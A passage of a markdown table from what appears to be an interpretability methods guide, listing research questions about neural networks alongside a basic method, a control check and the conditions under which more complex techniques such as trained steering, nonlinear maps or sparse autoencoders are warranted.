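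| Can we change a behaviour? | Prompt the model, then steer with a difference in means | Compare with unrelated vectors of the same length, and check for general damage | Both fail, and a trained method works on new inputs |
| Does the network use this information? | Erase it or patch it | Erase random directions, and train a new probe afterwards | Other components compensate, or the effect depends on several components at once |
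| Which algorithm does the network run? | Swap variables using a linear map | Use inputs on which rival algorithms give different answers | The linear map fails with several sets of labels, and a nonlinear map works on new kinds of input but not on random networks |
| Is there something nobody thought to look for? | Read transcripts and search the training data | Test each suspicion with a separate method | An SAE or a language-model explanation leads to a confirmed finding that the simpler search missed |
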